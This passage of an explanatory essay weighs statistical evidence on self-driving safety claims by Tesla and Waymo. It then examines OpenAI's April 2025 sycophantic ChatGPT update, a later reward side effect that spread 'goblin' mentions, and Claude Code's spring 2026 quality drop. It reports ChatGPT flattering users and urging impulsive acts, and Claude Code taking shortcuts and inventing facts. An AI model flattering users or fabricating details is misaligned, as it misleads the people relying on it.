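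The commuter's record shows a little more if he has not had even a minor scrape. Many drivers never report small crashes to the police. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, puts the estimated total number of crashes at about twice the number reported. With unreported crashes included, the commuter's upper bound is six or seven times the human average.

Other owners' clean records are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because many people can use a dangerous system without crashing. If 1,000 people each drove 70,000 miles with a system as safe as the average driver, about 790 of them would have no police-reported crash. That number would fall to about 630 if the system were twice as dangerous, and to about 100 if it were ten times as dangerous.

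A single crash would not be conclusive either. Suppose the commuter's system crashes either half as often or twice as often as the average driver. His clean record favours the safer possibility by a likelihood ratio of 1.4, while one crash in the same distance would favour the more dangerous one by 2.8. To bring the upper bound on his system's crash rate down to the human rate, he would need to travel about 900,000 miles without a crash, which is a lifetime of driving.

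Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so even a company's test fleet may have too short a record. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a death and C is the confidence required, the distance is

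n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the commuter would need almost 20,000 years.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone. If the cars' true death rate matched the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, objected that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes raises the minimum only slightly, to 291 million miles.

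Injuries and ordinary crashes are common enough that a few million miles without one would show that a fleet was no worse than human drivers. A company can collect good evidence about ordinary crashes long before it knows much about deaths, but one owner can collect little about either.

### What drivers learn from taking over

The commuter does learn from taking over. If he intervenes once every 500 miles, he has about 140 interventions after five years, enough to estimate his intervention rate to within about 17%, although he still has no crashes to count.

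The commuter cannot tell whether the system alone would be safer than the average driver, because he braked each time before he could see whether it would crash. If one intervention in 100 prevented a crash, the system alone would crash about once in 50,000 miles, six times as often as the average driver. If one in 1,000 did, it would crash once in 500,000 miles, which is better than average. It would match the average driver at about one in 600.

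Developers can analyse an intervention afterwards to work out what the car would have done and whether it would have crashed, as Kalra and Paddock describe. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who caused them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations provide evidence without endangering anyone, but they are only as reliable as their assumptions about how other road users would react.

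Without this analysis, interventions are more useful for comparing one period with another than for measuring danger. If the commuter had to take over ten times in the 5,000 miles before a software update and twice in the 5,000 miles after it, chance alone would produce a drop that large only about 2% of the time. He would have good reason to think something had changed. But he might have become more tolerant of the car's mistakes, which would reduce interventions even if the software had not improved.

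A driver's interventions can also reveal local problems. If he has had to take over at the same roundabout on eight of the last ten mornings, he should expect to do so tomorrow, whatever the national crash rate is. Crash statistics leave out this kind of knowledge, which comes from the exact roads where he will use the system.

His crash record, by contrast, measures the system and its driver together. Suppose the system alone would crash once in 10,000 miles, and he prevents 99 of every 100 crashes. Together they crash once in a million miles, less than a third as often as the average driver. If years without trouble make him less attentive and he prevents only 90 of every 100, they crash once in 100,000 miles, three times as often as the average driver. People tend to act as if failures they have not seen are unlikely, so a long clean record could make a crash more likely.

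### Tesla's claim to be ten times safer

A company that pools all its drivers' records avoids the problem of a small sample, but it can still choose a poor comparison. Tesla's executives have repeatedly said that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, a Reuters investigation in May 2026 found that Tesla had compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with all American crashes, including minor ones in which no airbag deployed. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older than the typical Tesla.

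In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but only about 1.1 crashes in which an airbag deploys in their own vehicle. As a rough estimate, then, the airbag mismatch in Tesla's method would make a car that is only as safe as the average human driver look almost four times safer.

The age of the cars probably matters less. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims that compared its cars with all human-driven vehicles and with human-driven models from 2018 to 2021. The results imply that these newer models had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall. Correcting for both problems would remove much of Tesla's tenfold advantage. The rest would still be the combined result of FSD and its drivers, on the roads where those drivers choose to use it.

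Tesla used similar figures in Europe. In an email asking Swedish regulators to approve FSD, a policy manager reportedly said it could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. According to Carscoops, the figures came from American data and were based on replacing every vehicle with a Tesla using FSD. About 100 people a day die on American roads, so Tesla was in effect claiming that FSD would prevent nearly nine in ten of those deaths. Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal have asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, whether it has evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them.

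Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a failure rate for the software that an owner is using today, because outsiders lack the mileage and the software version. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had filed about 85% of these reports, nearly 4,000. He concedes that this does not mean Tesla's systems are worse than others, because its customers probably also drive the most miles with driver assistance. But Tesla redacts the crash description in 99.9% of its reports and the software version in virtually all of them. Ford, General Motors, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

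Some of the harshest opinions of FSD come from people who worked on it. Reuters interviewed a former self-driving engineer and nine former data labellers, whose job was to review footage from the cars to help train the system. Weisberger (2026) recounts in *Tesla FSD is so good its trainers won’t ride in it* that seven of the nine labellers said they would not trust FSD to drive them. "We have all seen it fail," one Tesla insider told Reuters.

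The labellers had seen far more failures than any owner, but they saw a sample selected for failures. If a fleet drives a million miles a day and makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, a team that reviews every error would see 100 a day. An owner who drives 14,000 miles a year would need about 70 years to encounter that many. The team could see this many errors even if the system were safer than human drivers, because it doesn't review the uneventful miles.

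The former employees' opinion still deserves some weight. They know what kinds of mistakes the system makes, and they may know whether the same ones recurred after engineers tried to fix them. An owner could reasonably use that knowledge to decide when to watch the car most closely. But he cannot learn from it how often the mistakes occur, and the nine who agreed to talk to a reporter may not be typical of the rest.

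Selection can also work in a company's favour. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* describes a video that Waymo released with its latest figures. In one clip, a robotaxi stops in time when a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car. In another, a robotaxi avoids a cyclist who crosses on a red light at night. A viewer can't tell from these clips how often Waymo's cars succeed in such situations, just as a labeller can't tell how often Tesla's fail.

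### 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident

Tesla also runs robotaxis, some without supervision, so the unsupervised cars' record does not depend on an attentive owner. On 22 July 2026, the company's head of AI told investors that these cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

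This record is clean, like the commuter's, and about five times as long. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one notable incident in 127,000 miles. Even if every police-reported crash counted as notable, that bound would be 2.4 times the average human rate. Tesla would need over 900,000 clean miles to bring the bound down to the human rate.

How impressive the record is depends on the meaning of "notable". Human crash rates in Austin, Texas, where Tesla operates robotaxis, show how much:

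| If "notable" means | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance that average drivers would have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash that police record | 3.48 | 1.3 | 27% |
| A crash in which any airbag deploys | 2.32 | 0.9 | 41% |
| A crash with a serious injury or death | 0.17 | 0.06 | 94% |

If Tesla meant only serious injuries, almost any group of human drivers could have made the same announcement.

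A reported crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin seems to conflict with the announcement. Popa (2026), in *Tesla FSD "acid test" vs Austin robotaxi crash reality*, put it at one crash per 57,000 miles, four times the human rate, and contrasted it with the one crash per 5.3 million miles that Tesla's safety page gives for FSD. At the Austin rate, we would expect six or seven crashes in 380,000 miles, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 800. The unsupervised cars may have been much safer than the Austin rate suggests, Tesla may not have considered most of their crashes notable, or the Austin rate and the announcement may cover different cars and periods.

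The comparison with human drivers is also uneven because robotaxi companies have had to report many bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS summary, that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the Level 4 crashes that companies filed between 2021 and 2024. If that share applied to Tesla's cars in Austin, they would have about 3.9 reportable crashes per million miles, close to the human rate of 3.5. If every crash were reportable, they would have 17.5, five times the human rate.

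The true figure is probably between these figures. In June 2025 NHTSA raised its reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers, so recent robotaxi reports should include fewer trivial bumps. Tesla's announcement would also be consistent with the 22% share. If only 22% of crashes were notable, a fleet with the reported Austin crash rate would have a 23% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a notable crash.

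### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has a far longer record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 183 instead of about 1,024. It also calculates 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

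Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and includes them regardless of fault. It takes human crashes from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways. NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury crash count to include them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.

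Teoh and colleagues used a different method to check the comparison. They began with 1,692 records from Waymo and other companies, removed duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, and read the remaining 736 descriptions. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate in the same areas and years was 4.06 per million, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 75%.

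The researchers acknowledge that this method depends on judgement, and their judgements determine whether Waymo's crash rate is above or below that of human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample. Counting all of them would put its rate at 7.4 per million miles, well above the rate of police-reported human crashes. But for Waymo to match human drivers, about 203 of the 372 would have to be reportable, more than three times as many as the researchers counted. An error that large seems unlikely. Their judgements also fit the evidence of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the reports they judged clearly reportable and 16% of those they rejected.

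The two analyses agree closely on injury crashes overall, but less closely within cities:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis: its cars | Waymo's analysis: human drivers | Reduction | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo's cars | Teoh and colleagues: human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
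| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 | 1.73 | 77% |

In San Francisco, Waymo's estimate of the human injury rate is more than five times the estimate by Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo concentrated on the districts where its cars drive. So the exact size of the reduction is open to dispute. But even with the higher crash rate for Waymo's cars and the lower one for human drivers, Waymo has 55% fewer injury crashes across all areas.

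Small samples can mislead here too. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but Waymo's rate was based on only two reportable crashes in little more than half a million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and calculates that it had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Hughes (2026) questioned such comparisons in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objecting that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues largely agree. They say reading every description will become impractical as fleets grow, and they had to rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so researchers cannot check them in the same way.

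Another problem is that about half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Crashes of empty cars caused only property damage 81% of the time, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did. That is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction in injuries, though they may explain some of it.

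A passenger might also object that she is not the average driver. The human crash rate includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at their phones. If she is sober and careful, her crash rate may be well below that average, in which case taking a robotaxi would reduce her risk by less than 82%. Waymo has not calculated a comparable rate for attentive, sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

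Waymo does not yet report a separate rate for deaths and says it still has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Its 271 million miles are nearly the minimum that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that minimum applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

### Vivid events and riders' trust

Waymo's average also leaves out entire types of road and failure. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reported that month. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

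The 82% figure covers only ordinary streets, and even a figure that included freeways would not have counted this event, because there was no crash. The event is therefore weak evidence about Waymo's injury rate on city streets, but strong evidence that its software could not reliably handle a closed freeway. Several cars made the same mistake, as one would expect when they run similar software. An unusual situation can therefore make a thousand robotaxis fail in the same way, when a thousand human drivers would probably react differently from one another.

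Two earlier crashes affected trust in the whole industry. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a robotaxi run by General Motors' company Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. They add that such events may not represent how Level 4 cars usually crash.

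A strong reaction to one death can be reasonable when a fleet has driven few miles. Human drivers cover about 92 million miles per death. A company's cars are about nine times as likely to kill someone within their first three million miles if they are ten times as deadly as human drivers as they are if they are equally deadly. But such a death is evidence about that company's cars, and it would be a mistake to become equally suspicious of every robotaxi unless the companies shared the same weakness.

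Riding in a robotaxi teaches people very little about its crash rate. Someone who takes 500 rides of five miles each covers 2,500 miles. Her chance of being in an injury crash over that distance is 0.17% at Waymo's rate and about 0.9% at the human rate, so more than 99% of such riders would have a clean record either way. Riders do find out whether the car brakes smoothly, stops in awkward places or takes strange routes, which are good reasons to like or dislike the service.

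If riders trust robotaxis more than other people do, riding may not be the reason, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to get in. Researchers could separate the two explanations by surveying the same people before and after some of them take their first ride, ideally with free rides offered to a random half. Even if riding did increase trust, the increase would come mostly from comfort and familiarity, since almost no riders would have seen a crash.

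## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025: testers against metrics

A robotaxi rider learns little about the crash rate because she almost never sees a crash, but some faults are so common that a few people can notice them in an afternoon. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was wrong, but the company's measurements looked good and it launched the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days.

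### The checks before launch

The fullest official account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which came out a week after the update launched. The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click under an answer. It also included more recent training data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations.

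OpenAI checked new versions in four ways:

- Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experts inside the company talked with the model at length and judged how it behaved.
- Safety evaluations looked mostly at harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help. They also covered its answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
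- In small A/B tests, some users got the new version. OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used ChatGPT.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), engineers had made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

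The offline evaluations also looked good, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. That feeling was the only reason to hold back the update. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

### Launch and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a case in which ChatGPT called a user's proposal to sell excrement on a stick "genius". The user reported that ChatGPT had also recommended investing $30,000.

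Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who announced on 29 April that free users already had the old version back and paying users would have it later that day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

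The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they do not show that most people disliked the update. The better reason to call it a failure is that it violated OpenAI's own Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI also found that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

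### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

OpenAI's launch checks included no evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test measured whether users approved of the answers and came back. Flattery makes both more likely, so a more flattering version would score better.

A larger test makes a noisy metric more accurate, because chance errors tend to cancel out, but it does not help if the metric measures the wrong thing. Suppose 48% of users would prefer the new version if they judged only how useful its answers were, and flattery raises that share to 53%. A larger test would then make OpenAI more likely to choose the less useful version. A majority would favor the new version about 70% of the time in a test with 100 users, 97% of the time with 1,000, and practically always with 10,000.

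A later OpenAI metric really was noisy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety report on two newer models, covers A/B tests that measured bad responses to users in distress. Such responses were so rare, and the tests so small, that the results had "wide error bars". Testing more users would have narrowed them. For a sense of scale, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a test with 10,000 users in each group, about 15 per group would show such signs, and the number in one group would have to nearly double before the difference stood out from chance. With a million users in each group, a rise of about 7% would be enough.

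To correct the April test, OpenAI would have had to change the question or the people it asked. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answer. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes this remark in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) and calls the problem understudied. For example, someone who has just described his plan for a café will be pleased to read that it has potential, but a stranger rating the same answer has no such reason to like it.

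It also matters when users are asked to rate a response. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user clicks thumbs-up within seconds, long before learning whether the advice was good. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, quotes a user who had been "deeply convinced" by ChatGPT's sycophancy that a project would succeed. This user would probably have rated the chatbot highly during those conversations.

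The A/B test may still have measured users' approval correctly. About 10% of the discussions in the same study were positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and one mental health professional defended ChatGPT's affirming style. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained of losing their rapport with the old model. Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

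Lambert also raises the possibility that the April version was a much better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, an average over all uses would have favoured it even with a perfect measure of quality. To detect the failure, OpenAI would have needed separate results for people seeking personal advice, a use it admitted it had not focused on at the time.

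### Why a few testers could notice it

OpenAI has not said how often the April version flattered its users. If one answer in ten was noticeably sycophantic, a tester who read 50 answers would have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one sycophantic answer, and would see five on average.

The fault was also visible in a single answer. Anyone can see that praise for a soggy cereal café is excessive, whereas the office administrator has to check each amount against the original invoice to know whether the system copied it correctly. OpenAI's testers were better placed than ordinary users to spot it because they were experienced designers of model behaviour who knew the Model Spec well. They judged whether an answer met that standard, while users in the A/B test indicated whether they liked it. The testers also mostly weren't asking about their own plans, so they had less reason to enjoy the praise.

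These advantages disappear when the harm builds up over a long conversation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One man came to believe he had invented a formula that would break the internet. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so such cases could be far too rare for a small team to find in spot checks, and each answer might look only a little too encouraging on its own.

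The testers' unease also did not keep every sycophantic version out of ChatGPT. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, had come out in late March, and Altman soon wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. It is unclear whether testers had objected to GG before its launch. Testers who judge each new version partly by how it differs from the last could miss a fault that grows slowly over several updates.

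### How much weight a tester's unease deserves

On 2 May, Willison wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake seemed to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Lambert quotes a rule from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." The April update is a single case, so it can't establish that anecdotes are usually right.

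It is also uncertain what the testers said. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

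The two accounts may describe different people, or OpenAI may have meant only its formal tests. The lesson for other companies depends on what the testers reported. If they reported only a vague feeling, OpenAI had to weigh it against good metrics. If they identified sycophancy, OpenAI could have measured it before launch, for example by giving the old and new versions the same 200 bad business ideas and counting how often each one praised them. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

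Even a clear record of the warning would not show testers' false-alarm rate, meaning how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published that rate. People search for ignored warnings after a bad launch, but they have little reason to look up which testers were worried when a launch goes well. Lambert says that odd-feeling models are common in AI development, and that testers can struggle to tell whether they are only convincing themselves that a model is good or bad. If he is right, false alarms may be common too.

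Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones. The value of their unease then depends on how many harmless updates also make them uneasy:

| Share of harmless updates that make testers uneasy | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Chance that an update is faulty, given a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 82% |
| 10% | 8 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 15% |
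| 80% | 1 | 10% |

Suppose releasing a faulty update does five times as much damage as delaying a harmless one. OpenAI should then delay whenever the chance of a fault is above one in six, or about 17%. After a warning, it should delay if testers wrongly flag 10% of harmless updates, and launch if they wrongly flag 50%. The April case fits either rate, because testers who notice most real faults would probably have caught this one however often they flag harmless updates.

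OpenAI could estimate the rate by having testers write down a verdict on each update before they see the metrics, and checking how each launch turned out. But it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. At that pace the estimate would stay rough for a long time, unless OpenAI also used the many candidate versions that it never released.

In the meantime, a warning from testers could lead to more tests instead of an immediate decision to launch or cancel. Asking testers for the ten answers that bothered them most would take little time, and a false alarm would then waste a day or two of work instead of months. This approach is sensible even when the false-alarm rate is high, as long as testers feel uneasy somewhat more often about faulty updates than about harmless ones.

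### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, add sycophancy to its launch evaluations, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. A model tends to do well on a score it was trained to improve, so the fall in the test score is weaker evidence than it looks. The A/B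 result is better evidence because it comes from real conversations, though it also depends on how OpenAI defines sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an October 2025 comparison in which Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation, which neither a spot check nor a test of single answers would be likely to reveal.

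There is less evidence that OpenAI now blocks launches over behaviour. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1 Instant, although the model did worse than the previous version on two new tests of behaviour. The tests used deliberately difficult conversations:

| Share of responses that broke OpenAI's rules | Previous version (October 2025) | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 5.6% | 11.7% |
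| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 1.4% | 5.5% |

OpenAI called these declines slight. The A/B measurements suggested a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but statistical confidence in both was low. The launch may have been reasonable, since the model did better than the August version on both tests and real conversations are rarely that difficult. But a company can say that a behaviour may block a launch without specifying how much worse it must get to do so.

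Users then complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in the model's answers and asked colleagues to include those words in their check. They found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch. The cause was another reward signal, which OpenAI had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality and which tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin", and the habit had also spread to answers without the personality.

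The mentions of goblins were harmless, but they are a second example of a reward changing behaviour in an unintended way, and of people noticing the change before any evaluation detected it. The researcher had seen only a few mentions, which could easily have been chance, but a count confirmed the hunch. When OpenAI employees later began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool, they noticed the habit immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

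OpenAI has also improved its tests of long conversations. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduces evaluations in which a simulated user reacts to the model's answers, so each conversation can develop differently. They cover mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports similar results on the same tests. However, the safety results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant do not include a sycophancy score like the one for GPT-5, so outsiders cannot use these reports to tell whether GPT-5's improvement lasted.

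Outsiders cannot easily tell whether testers have since stopped a bad update, because OpenAI's system cards cover models it has released. OpenAI still has commercial reasons to favour versions that users return to. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

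## Claude Code in spring 2026: users noticed faults that evaluations missed

OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about an update before its launch, but the warnings about Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, came from paying users. In March and April 2026, many of them said that it had become worse, but Anthropic's staff and evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first. On 23 April the company announced that it had found three faults. Quality had dropped, as users had said, though many had been mistaken about the cause.

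Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks. If a programmer asks it to fix a login page, it reads the relevant files, edits some of them, runs tests and uses the results to decide what to do next. Each read, edit or test run is a tool call, and a long task can take hundreds. One of Anthropic's Claude models chooses the tool calls, and the software around the model, called the harness, carries them out. The harness also gives the model standing instructions and determines how much of the earlier conversation it sees and how hard it reasons before acting. Anthropic can therefore make Claude Code better or worse without changing the model, and users see only the combined result.

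### The complaints and Anthropic's first replies

Heavy users said Claude increasingly ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made mistakes in complex work, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, found it "extremely sloppy" even at maximum reasoning effort. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub, where Anthropic collects bug reports. She wrote that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering and included an analysis of thousands of session logs. When her analysis appeared, a public tracker that benchmarked Claude Code daily still showed a normal status, according to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026).

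Many users thought that Anthropic had secretly weakened, or "nerfed", the model. Others suspected that it reduced quality at busy times because it was short of computing power. They had some reason to suspect rationing. On 26 March, according to VentureBeat (2026), Anthropic announced that users would exhaust their allowances faster during peak hours on weekdays. It expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentions another possible explanation, which is that even if a tool's quality stays the same, people who were once amazed by it get used to it, expect more of it and notice its flaws.

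Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied to Laurenzo on GitHub and posted the same reply on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. He named two changes that could have affected reasoning. Since 9 February the model had decided how long to reason at each step, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. In early March Anthropic had also lowered the default effort setting from high to medium and told users in a notice inside the product. Users could raise the setting to get more reasoning. Cherny replied "This is false" on X to the accusation that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code.

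Later, one user sent Cherny five transcripts of bad sessions. Cherny posted that the sessions were already using high effort, so the default setting could not be to blame. He said Claude had not reasoned in the steps where it invented facts, such as a version number. He suspected adaptive thinking and said his team was investigating, but Anthropic had already closed Laurenzo's complaint. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026) adds that Cherny, when asked, said he knew of no internal change that could have caused the decline. Anthropic later identified a bug that had entered the product on 26 March.

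### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the account of 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the harness:

| Change | Active | Purpose | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Those on the default setting |
| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster return to old sessions | Those left idle for over an hour |
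| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | Those using the new instructions |

Anthropic's evaluations showed that lower effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged this a good trade, but later called the decision wrong. An average over many tasks can make such a change look harmless. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and unaffected, while success on the hard ones falls from 60% to 40%. The average falls by only two percentage points, but a programmer who uses Claude Code only for hard tasks succeeds a third less often. She could restore the old setting with one command, if she knew about it. Most users kept the new default. One wrote on Hacker News that he noticed the change only after the quality "nosedived", and that he lost about a day's work as a result.

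The caching bug was harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic also caches the conversation, storing the processed text so that it doesn't have to be processed again for each new message. The cache expires when a session has been idle for a while. To reduce the text that would then need processing again, Anthropic decided that Claude Code would discard the older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour.

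Instead, it discarded the older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also prevented Anthropic from reusing the stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users used up their allowances unusually fast.

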